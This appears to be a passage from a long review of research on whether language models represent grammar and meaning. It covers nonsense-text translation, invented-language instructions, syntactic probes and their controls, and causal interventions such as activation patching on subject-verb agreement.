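Because the nonsense strings were random, $p(s \mid w)$ is the same for every English text that fits the remaining skeleton of function words, endings and repetitions, and zero for every text that doesn't. The best guess is therefore the most probable English text with that skeleton. This would explain why *Great Expectations* was recovered almost word for word, since a model assigns a far higher probability to a text it has nearly memorised than to the other texts that fit. It also fits the finding that common words were easier to recover than rare ones. The ten best-translated words included "think", "know", "guess", "want" and "tell". These resemble the verbs that Gillette's adults guessed most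 easily from grammar, but they are also very common, so either grammar or frequency could explain why they were translated well.

The calculation makes the "BLANK" result odder. An ideal translator could never do better with blanks than with nonsense words, because it could replace the nonsense words with blanks itself. If the improvements on some passages were not luck, the nonsense words must have been hindering the model.

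### One passage, cue by cue

*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) includes a nonsense version of a sports article about an American football player named Smith. The article appeared on the day of the test, so no model had trained on it. In the nonsense version, Smith becomes Sheight, who has had a year in which "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs with the Phlal". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated this part almost perfectly.

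| Nonsense | Available cues | Translation | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| dwoiseed | "he" before it, "-ed", a count after it | had | recorded |
| 88 plonges for 884 spelchs | two plural nouns joined by "for"; the second number is about ten times the first | 88 receptions for 884 yards | 88 receptions for 884 yards |
| the Phlal | "with the" and a capital letter | the Eagles | the Dolphins |
| a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose | dollar sign, hyphen, and "weash" elsewhere in the passage | a one-year deal for $12 million | a one-year extension for $12 million |
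| plulk scrowth | position after "of" | steady growth | relative mediocrity |

Most of the meaning the model recovered probably came from the numbers. "88 of these for 884 of those" strongly suggests football, because ten yards per reception (catch) is an ordinary figure for a football player. Once the topic is football, "the Phlal" is likely to be a team, and the unit after "for $12" is likely to be millions. But nothing in the passage favours the Dolphins over the Eagles, and the model guessed the wrong team.

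The last row of the table is a more serious mistake. The article warns that a team is buying Smith at his peak, after seven mediocre years. The translation describes those years as steady growth, so the warning reads almost as praise. The skeleton contained a hint, because the sentence about the great season continues with "but that doesn't". The model kept the "but" and lost the criticism it introduced. Word order and function words were enough to recover the subject, the statistics and the contract, but not the writer's opinion, which was the point of the article.

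### Why only reasoning models succeed

Lupyan and Yang report that base models, which have only had the first stage of training on text prediction, can't do the task at all. Chat models do it badly, and only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do it well. This affects what the result shows about hidden states, because the calculation above requires both estimating how probable a given text is and searching through all the texts that fit a skeleton. Prediction trains a model to do the first but not the second. A reasoning model can try out words on the assumption that a passage is about football, then start again if a later sentence doesn't fit. A model that doesn't write out intermediate steps has to commit to the first word of its translation straight away.

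Failure at the task therefore doesn't prove that a base model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) points out that a base model's surprisals reveal knowledge of grammar, although the model fails when asked directly whether a sentence is grammatical. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly suggests that the best models may do better at everyday reasoning because later training taught them to form abstractions that suit the task, rather than because their representations are more abstract.

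Models do less well on a test that needs no search or explanation. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) uses minimal pairs to check whether models understand what a construction means. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", for instance, a model should give a higher probability to Gianna providing the receipt than to Nancy providing it. When Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words in four constructions with nonsense, the scores of Llama 3.1 70B fell sharply to just above chance. This seems to count against the structure view, though a single sentence offers few clues to combine. Lupyan and Yang also found that translations improved as they added more sentences.

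Researchers know a little about what happens to function words in a single pass. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) reports that in models trained on text with natural function words, a few attention heads account for most of the attention to those words. When the researchers made function words a less reliable guide to sentence structure, that attention was spread much more widely. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) found that the hidden states of function words gradually come to reveal a document's topic almost as well as those of content words do. But these documents contained real content words, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens in a page of nonsense. Lupyan and Yang say they have only "the vaguest outlines" of how their models make sense of such text.

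People are worse at this, though perhaps better than they think. In an earlier study, De Luca and Lupyan had adults read a nonsense version of a children's story, about 600 words long, in which "stronk" stood for "cricket". Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as its meaning, while none of the people who hadn't read the story did.

### Instructions that go against familiar patterns

The nonsense passages still follow the patterns of English. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead described the rules of invented languages in plain English, gave no examples, and asked for output that looks like almost nothing in the training data. They tested four models, all well behind today's best: GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3. They ran Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, which made five settings, and collected 50 outputs per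 rule from each.

One set of prompts contained letter pairs that are very rare in English. These pairs made up about 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's stories when the prompt listed them but asked for an ordinary story, and 57% when it described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. Both prompts contained the pairs, so echoing alone wouldn't explain GPT-4o's results. For the base Llama model, the two prompts made no reliable difference.

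Another rule required models to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with "-qw". When the instructions also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first, every model produced less similar verbs. This goes against a strong pattern in ordinary text, where neighbouring words tend to be related.

The translation rules were much harder. In one, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying the ending gives the wrong tense. All five settings came closer to the answer than random strings did. A second version used mostly digits and punctuation. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of about 0.65, GPT-4o came next at 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama scored 0. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 did no better than GPT-4o. The model and its training were the same in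 both settings, so it did worse because it had no chance to work through the rules, not because it didn't know them.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can act on the meaning of an instruction even when familiar patterns favor a different response. They looked only at outputs, so they can't identify the kind of representation responsible. Other work with invented languages also finds that familiarity helps. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) reports that large models mostly follow grammatical instructions but do worse with unusual word orders. *ConlangBench* (2026), which tests models on existing invented languages, suggests that they translate these languages partly by using words they know from natural languages.

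### Whether structure is still only form

In *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a post in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio responds to the article by Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas that word order, function words and repetition are all part of a text's form. Bender and Koller accepted from the start that models learn form, so a model that uses it very well doesn't refute them. Salvaggio adds that a person wrote the original passage, so its structure was meaningful before the model saw it.

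The link between grammatical structure and topic can also lead a model to disregard what the words mean. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 models on facts in which each type of fact, such as which country a place is in, always appeared in the same grammatical pattern. The largest model gave the expected answer 94% of the time. When key words were replaced with their opposites but the pattern was kept, it still gave that answer 93% of the time, although the question now meant something else. When the original facts were put into a pattern from another topic, it was right only 40% of the time. The pattern wasn't enough by itself, since the model gave the expected answer only 13% of the time when the same pattern was filled with random words.

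Salvaggio's reply works as a defence of Bender and Koller, because translating nonsense into English only connects one set of words with another. The octopus in their thought experiment might learn to do that without ever seeing a football. But the cruder idea that models learn only which particular words tend to occur together still fails, because "plonges" had never appeared next to "spelchs" in any model's training data.

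These results are encouraging for Piantadosi and Hill's view that a word gets much of its meaning from its relations to other words, but they also show a limit. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tried a Reddit post in which a shopper asks whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw. From the nonsense version, OpenAI's o3 produced a question about whether the flavouring MSG is safe to eat in the United States. When they put back only the word "Netherlands", it wrote about Dutch smoked beef from the sandwich-meat shelf and a couple who had tried some before reading the label. Nearly everything was right except the animal. Both meats are sold sliced for sandwiches and leave foreigners unsure whether to cook them, so the relations that remained in the text fit beef as well as bacon.

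## What probes recover about grammar and what a probe can prove

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" to explain why training on prediction might lead a model to learn grammar. The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one without food. A model that connects "was" with "chef" should predict that the chef will stock up and return to the restaurant, while a model that connects it with "store" should predict that the chef will try another shop. Probes are the usual way to check whether a model's hidden states contain such connections.

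Linguists draw the connections as a dependency tree, in which every word except one attaches to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased the cat", "dog" and "cat" attach to "chased" as its subject and object, and each "the" attaches to its noun. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them:

| | The (first) | dog | chased | the (second) | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
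| The (first) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| chased | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| the (second) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Chased" and the second "the" are neighbours in the sentence but two steps apart in the tree. The tree can be redrawn from the table of distances, because its links are the pairs of words at distance 1.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether such a table can be read from hidden states. Their probe is a single matrix $B$. To predict the distance between words $i$ and $j$, it subtracts one hidden state from the other, multiplies the result by $B$, squares each number and adds them up:

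$$\hat d(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 .$$

Training adjusts $B$ until these predictions are as close as possible to the true tree distances $d(i,j)$, for every pair of words in every training sentence $s$:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left|\, d(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \right| .$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of words in the sentence. The same $B$ has to work for all sentences.

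Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but didn't know why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, gave a mathematical reason. Put "chased" at the origin, and place every other word one unit away from the word it attaches to, each time in a new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones:

$$\text{chased} = (0,0,0,0), \quad \text{dog} = (1,0,0,0), \quad \text{cat} = (0,1,0,0),$$
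$$\text{The (first)} = (1,0,1,0), \quad \text{the (second)} = (0,1,0,1).$$

Subtracting "cat" from "dog" gives $(1,-1,0,0)$, and the squares add up to 2, as in the table. For the two uses of "the", the difference is $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and the squares add up to 4. The recipe works for any tree. Ordinary distances, without squaring, can't match every tree. In "Yesterday the dog chased the cat", three words attach to "chased", so each would have to be 1 away from "chased" and 2 away from the other two. "Chased" would then have to be exactly halfway between each pair, which is impossible for three different points.

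This layout could arise if each word simply sat a random step away from the word it attaches to, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. BERT's actual layout is rougher. Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of a link, which should be 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the type of link.

To get a tree from the predicted distances, a program joins the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. On newspaper sentences that the probe hadn't trained on, Hewitt and Manning recovered 82.5% of the links from BERT-large, the bigger of BERT's two original versions. Joining each word to the next one recovers 48.9%. (In the dog sentence it would get three links out of four, so short sentences are a poor test.)

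A more informative comparison uses ELMo, a 2018 model with an older design than the transformer. The probe recovered 77.0% of the links from the trained model, and 59.8% when the layer that combines words in context had random weights. The probe can therefore achieve much of its score even when the model hasn't learned how words combine, and training adds about 17 points.

The grammatical information is also compact. Each hidden state in BERT-large has 1,024 numbers, but increasing the output of $B$ beyond 64 or 128 numbers did not improve the probe. Researchers still use much the same method. For example, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a structural probe with 64 dimensions.

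### Adding the type and direction of each link

In both "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", "cat" and "dog" are one step from "chased" and two steps from each other, so the structural probe can't distinguish the two sentences. Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to recover each word's depth, its number of steps from the root, but "dog" and "cat" have the same depth in both sentences.

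The polar probe of Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, also uses direction. If two words are linked, then $B(h_i - h_j)$ is an arrow from one to the other. As before, the length of the arrow should show that there is a link. In addition, training pushes arrows for the same grammatical relation to point the same way, and arrows for different relations to be at right angles. For two arrows $a$ and $a'$, the added penalty is

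$$\big(\cos(a,a') - 1[\text{same relation}]\big)^2 ,$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the relations match and 0 if they don't. To identify a new link, the probe compares its arrow with the average arrow for each relation. An arrow that lies along the "subject" line marks a subject, and whether it points forwards or backwards shows which of the two words depends on the other.

Diego-Simón and colleagues scored the arrows by how often those for two links of the same type were more alike than those for two links of different types. Chance would be 50%. The polar probe reached 95%. The structural probe reached 74%, below the 80% for raw hidden states with no probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect that raw states do this well because nouns cluster with nouns and verbs with verbs, which narrows down the possible relations. The polar probe scored 50% on a model with random weights, so the probe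 can't create the pattern by itself.

A stricter score counts a link only if the probe correctly identifies its existence, direction and type. By that measure, the polar probe recovered 70.2% of links from BERT-large, compared with 62.9% from Llama-2 and 60.6% from Mistral, both open models with 7 billion parameters. BERT's lead over these much larger models probably has to do with its access to the whole sentence, since Llama-2 and Mistral can attend only to earlier words.

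The same relation also looked alike in simple and complex sentences. The words of "The book fascinates my teacher" had nearly the same arrangement when Diego-Simón and colleagues inserted "that the boy besides the car reads" after "book". This gives some support to the structure view, because a model that stored stock phrases would probably not represent the interrupted sentence like the short one.

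### Where these probes fail

Most links in ordinary text are short and easy, so an average score can hide systematic mistakes. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, 2025) trained both probes on ordinary web text, then tested them on 80,000 artificial sentences designed to be difficult in known ways.

The probes lost the most accuracy when other words separated the subject from its verb. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words cut accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural one. Depth also reduced accuracy, and for links about ten levels down in a tree, the probes did no better than raw hidden states. Distance mattered more than depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did best on "fox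 protects", which is the most deeply nested link but joins two neighbouring words.

A single phrase between subject and verb could cause the probes to make errors. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". A tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra one displaced a correct link inside "to the cabinet". The probes got more trees wrong than right on sentences like this, though they did somewhat better with BERT's hidden states. They also made more mistakes when both nouns were singular or both plural, whereas a second noun of the same number makes a model more confident about which verb form to predict.

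How surprising the words were in context made almost no difference to the probes' performance. This is mild evidence against the surface view, on which one might expect probes to do well on predictable word combinations and badly on unusual ones. But a preference for linking neighbouring words is also a crude rule that works for much of ordinary English.

It is unclear whether the bias comes from the model or the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that the probes were trained mostly on links between neighbouring words, which could have caused the bias. The model may also store distant links in a form that a single matrix can't recover, or may not store them reliably.

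### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. A probe trains on thousands of labelled sentences, and it might learn that "dog" is a noun and "chased" is a verb. The hidden states would then need to contain only the identity of each word, which is already in the input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random. The word keeps that label in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

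For links between words, the random rule assigned each word to attach always to itself, always to the first word of the sentence, or always to the last. These are some of the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Task | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | part of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 units | part of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
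| Small neural network, 10 units | part of speech | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Bilinear (one matrix scores each pair of words) | links | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 units | links | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The linear probe and the larger network are nearly tied on real parts of speech. But the network can also learn almost any nonsense labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When predicting links between words, the network did better on the random rule than on English grammar. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes such as a single matrix, although the bilinear probe's 6.6 is also low.

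The networks' mistakes also show how a powerful probe can assemble an answer from separate clues. The networks often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the networks detected a proper noun and a plural-looking ending separately and combined the two.

Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may just reflect that it makes individual words easier to identify.

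*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks measure memory for words and look quite unlike real language, because in them a word such as "love" is either a noun or a verb and never both. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it appear the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite. The random labels depend on word identity, which hidden states contain, so some of a high control score may come from the language model rather than the probe.

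Control tasks work best when researchers design them around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from models' written reasoning. A probe could have relied on how far along the reasoning a state was, so the control labels depended on position instead of words. All 50 main probes still beat a control that shuffled labels among states at the same position.

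### Probing nonsense sentences

A probe for grammar could pass the control task and still rely on what the words mean. Given "bone", "dog" and "buried" in any order, most people would guess that the dog is the subject, and a probe could use the same kind of information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes a bit too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that the hidden states really encode the property.

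Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with nonsense words. They trained probes on normal English and tested them on sentences where invented words with regular English endings replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The syntax trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on grammar should have done equally well.

All the probes did worse. One had the same form as the structural probe but was trained directly to predict the correct tree. The share of links it recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only word vectors and positions, so a good deal of its performance remained.

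The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by how well its predicted distances correlated with the true ones. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and always gives the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, or by 53%, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by joining each word to the next.

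Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that BERT lacks grammar. Their probes had trained only on meaningful sentences, so they may have learned to use meaning because it was available, even if the hidden states also contained purely grammatical information. A probe trained on nonsense would be a fairer test, but they didn't have enough invented words to train one. Their result seems at odds with the later finding that surprising words hardly affect probes, possibly because a surprising word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech, whereas an invented one has neither. Reasoning models can recover much of a nonsense passage, but they do so over many steps, and a probe uses the hidden states from only one.

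They also argue that recovering an undirected tree without labels is too easy a test. A sentence of five words has only 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are far more common than others. With directions and 36 possible relations, there are just over a billion:

$$5^{3} = 125, \qquad 5 \cdot 5^{3} \cdot 36^{4} = 1{,}049{,}760{,}000 .$$

This makes the polar probe's 60–70% on fully labelled links more impressive than it looks next to the structural probe's 82.5%. However, the polar probe too was trained and scored on ordinary text.

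### Predicting hidden states from grammar

If a probe identifies parts of speech with 85% accuracy, it may be identifying each word and inferring the category from that, because most words nearly always belong to one part of speech. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Beyond Decodability* by reversing the direction of prediction. Their *encoding probe* predicts the hidden state from a description of the word.

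For BERT, the description includes a standard vector for the word that is the same in every context, along with grammatical information such as its part of speech, its relation to the word it attaches to and its depth in the tree. A linear regression predicts each number in the hidden state from all of this. The error is the share of the variation in hidden states that the prediction misses:

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2 .$$

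Here $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation around the average. Shen and colleagues then remove the grammatical information, fit the regression again and measure how much the error rises. If grammar were only a by-product of word identity, removing it should not raise the error, because the word vectors would supply the same information.

Removing the grammatical features raised the error in every layer of BERT, so grammar explains something about the hidden states that the word vectors don't. Removing the word vectors raised it more, so words explain more of the hidden states than grammar does. These results depend on how the features are grouped. The grammatical group included the word's position and the length of the sentence, and BERT needs to store position whether or not it has learned any grammar, so some of the contribution credited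 to grammar may come from position alone.

A property can be easy to read from a hidden state and still make up very little of it. Shen and colleagues showed this with a speech model they trained to recognise who was speaking. An ordinary probe could identify individual speech sounds from the model's top layers with fair accuracy, but removing those sounds from the encoding probe's inputs barely changed its error. Those layers consisted almost entirely of information about the speaker. Like other probes, the encoding probe doesn't show what information the model uses.

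### What 337 articles found

Probing results depend on the model, the sentences and the design of the probe, so it helps to look across many studies. Graichen and colleagues systematically reviewed articles up to July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering grammatical information. Among 56 of them that compared layers, the middle layers most often gave the best results.

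The review also collected scores on the BLiMP minimal pairs. Models averaged 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. This average includes many small and old models, so it isn't a good estimate for current ones. The best model in the review matched or beat people in 7 of the 11 categories. Models that did well in one category also tended to do well in the others, which suggests a general ability rather than separate tricks.

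The differences between categories matter more for layered meaning. The median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement, such as that between subject and verb, but below 75% for most phenomena that involve meaning as well as form. One example is the word "ever", which needs something like a negative, so "Nobody has ever left" is fine but "Somebody has ever left" is not. Others include quantifiers such as "every" and the rules for which noun a pronoun can refer to. Ellipsis, the omission of words that a reader can fill in, was an exception with high scores, but BLiMP tests only a few kinds of it, which may be easy. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that models can handle the missing verb in "You shouldn't have".

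Probing studies reported success about equally often for the phenomena that models handled well and the ones they handled badly. If probe accuracy measured how well a model had learned a piece of grammar, these studies should have reported success more often for the phenomena that models handled well.

The 85% should also be discounted somewhat, because researchers are more likely to publish a probe that works than one that doesn't, and the review counts what authors reported rather than checking each result against a common standard. The evidence is also narrow. 69% of the articles cover only English, and BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% together with its variants. In studies of 113 languages outside the benchmarks, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points with each step down a scale that ranks languages by how much digital material they have.

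### What a successful probe licenses

Raw text contains all the information needed to parse it, since parsing programs work from text alone. A model's first hidden states also contain this information, if one keeps track of word order. Hewitt and Liang observe that a powerful enough probe with enough training data could therefore learn any task from hidden states that preserve the input. Finding that hidden states contain the information needed to parse a sentence is therefore not a discovery.

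If one matrix can recover most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT's middle layers, but much less from word vectors or an untrained network, then the model, rather than the probe, has computed much of how the words relate to each other. A successful probe supports the claim that training has made this information easy for that kind of probe to extract from that kind of sentence. The BERT results support this claim even after allowing for the help the probe gets from word meaning. They are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the surface view, which holds that models store only which words occur together.

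A failed probe proves even less, because the model may encode the information in a form that the probe can't detect. If a probe wrongly links "are" to "cabinet", for example, the model may still have the right link. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports that probe accuracy failed to predict how 32 models performed on tests of grammar.

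Probes for a second message need the same precautions. Suppose a probe predicts from the hidden states after "You shouldn't have" whether the speaker is secretly complaining. If every complaint in its training data involved a scented candle, the probe might have learned only to detect candles. A fair test would include speakers who love candles and dislike scarves, and check that the probe still works on presents that were not in its training data.

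## Whether models use the grammar found inside them

A probe can detect from a hidden state that "keys" is plural even if nothing later in the model depends on that information. Testing whether anything does depend on it requires an intervention, most commonly activation patching. Subject–verb agreement is a convenient test case because the two sentences being compared can be almost identical and the right answer is a single word.

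### Swapping one part of the computation

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, worked with pairs like these:

- The key to the cabinet → is
- The keys to the cabinet → are

To patch a hidden state, a researcher runs the model on the plural sentence and saves the hidden states. The researcher then runs the model on the singular sentence, replacing one state, such as the one at "key" after layer 3, with the saved state from "keys". The model finishes the computation as usual and gives new probabilities for "is" and "are". If "are" is now more probable, the model's choice of verb depends on something at that place. If nothing changes, either the information wasn't there or it reached the verb by another path. The same procedure works for smaller parts of the model, such as the output of one attention head.

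Yao and colleagues call the untouched singular sentence the base, $b$, and the plural sentence the source, $s$. They measure the model's preference by an agreement gap, averaged over many pairs:

$$G = \text{average of } \log \frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} .$$

The gap should be positive for the base and negative for the source. In Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers, it was 3.48 at the end of training, which makes the right verb form about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. If $C$ is the part of the model that the researcher swaps, its sufficiency is

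$$\text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}} .$$

Suppose the gap is 3.5 for the base, −3.5 for the source and −2.1 after the swap. The sufficiency is then 5.6/7, or 80%, so the swap has 80% of the effect of changing "key" to "keys" in the text. Yao and colleagues also measure necessity, by replacing $C$ with its average value over many sentences and checking how much of the gap disappears. A part with a backup elsewhere in the model could be sufficient without being necessary.

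In the trained Pythia-1B, one attention head and 18 of the 131,072 neurons carried most of the agreement signal. (A neuron here is one value inside the small network that each layer applies to each token.) The head passed the subject's number (singular or plural) along a single direction. The same parts worked for other sentence types and for sentences from Wikipedia. This is close to the route that Solinsky and Pakhomov proposed for "The man I saw yesterday". It is also good evidence for the structure view, because a model that only stored which words occur together would be unlikely to send the number of many different nouns through one channel.

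The nearest noun still had some influence, though. Yao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both sentences, and Pythia-1B did so for 94.8% of pairs. Its mistakes were on sentences where the second noun differed in number from the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet". The model had scored 99.0% much earlier in training.

The model learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, and its scores changed little afterwards, but the mechanism kept changing. Early on, two attention heads carried grammatical number. By the end, a different head carried it, and fewer neurons were involved. So a model can give nearly the same answers by different means at different times, and the change can't be detected from its test scores alone.

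Results from other models are more mixed. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) also found that one attention head in Google's Gemma 2B writes the subject's number in a single direction. But *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found no single head clearly responsible in the small version of GPT-2. The results may differ because of the models or the methods.

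### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

English has several kinds of agreement. A verb agrees with its subject, "these" agrees with "cats", and "themselves" agrees with "girls". In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) asked whether models use the same parts to handle these kinds of agreement. They studied seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on the 67 contrasts in BLiMP. For each contrast, they compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences and picked the 1% of units (single numbers in the hidden states) that differed most. When they picked units separately from each half of a contrast's sentences, 63% to 95% of the units were the same.

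They then set the chosen units to zero and tested the model on new sentences. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed the same number of random units. The drop varied widely between models. Gemma 3 lost 20.9 points, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.8.

The result also depends on how the units are switched off. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set activations to an average value instead of zero, the drop was 7.9 points for the chosen units and 5.8 for random ones. This average was almost zero in most of the models, so one or two models probably account for most of the change. Still, the evidence that these particular units matter is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

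The three kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other, and only 6% to 8% with other grammatical contrasts. This would be expected if models had learned something like a general category of agreement. But some of the shared units may respond to anything odd in a sentence. To check this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues swapped in nouns and verbs that made sentences strange without making them ungrammatical. The units that responded to these sentences overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, close to the 15% overlap between the two least similar kinds of agreement. The researchers didn't test whether removing the shared units damages all three kinds of agreement at once. Such damage would be the most direct evidence that the models use these units for a common purpose.

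No unit in any model was among the chosen 1% for all 67 contrasts, and contrasts involving quantifiers such as "every" shared few units even with each other. This fits the mixed view better than one general grammar system, although such a system could be spread over many units in a way this method would miss.

### Grammatical features across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features instead of single units. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set:

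$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \text{error}.$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, each $v_i$ is a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features at any one token. They trained autoencoders on the middle layer of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya 23. Llama 3's training text was over 90% English, while Aya 23 was built for 23 languages.

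For each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, the researchers trained a separate probe in each language and found the 32 features that most influenced its answer. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the top 32 for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When the researchers removed every feature shared by at least two languages, the Llama 3 probes' accuracy fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance.

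The intervention changed the probes' outputs, and the probes are not part of the model. The result therefore shows how the model encodes the information, but not whether the model uses it.

Their second experiment does concern the model's own output. While the model was translating between English, French, German and Turkish, they set a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal value. Changing the tense feature, for example, could turn a present-tense translation into the past tense. Changing one feature was often enough, and it rarely affected the other grammatical properties. This is hard to explain on the surface view, since a feature that works in several languages can't just record which words go together in one of them.

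However, Brinkmann and colleagues often had to set the features to values far outside their normal range, and to tune those values for each property and language. Some attempts had no effect or produced nonsense. The experiment shows that these features can control grammar in the output, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at their ordinary values. Patching has an advantage here because it inserts numbers that the model computed for a real sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the text the model wrote.

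Languages seem to share only some of the units a model uses for grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that in Gemma 3, the units for agreement in Russian overlapped with those for English by 10%, and those for Chinese by 2%. In a comparison of 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units.

### Sentences with a displaced object

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it, whereas an object normally comes after the verb. The sentence can therefore end at "liked", while "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Many other English constructions have a filler and a gap, including "It was the boy that the man liked" and "Actually, the boy the man liked". Under most theories of grammar, these constructions share an underlying structure.

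Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether models treat them alike. They used seven such constructions and Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which gave similar results. Ordinary patching would transfer everything in a hidden state, so they used a variant that changes it along only one direction. If $b$ and $s$ are the hidden states for the base and source sentences, and $a$ is a direction of length 1, the new state is

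$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\, a .$$

The new state matches the source along $a$ and the base in every other direction. Training chooses $a$ so that the intervention makes the model predict the source sentence's continuation. For example, changing the state at "liked" in "I know that the man liked" should make a full stop more likely than "him". Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on some constructions and tested them on one they left out.

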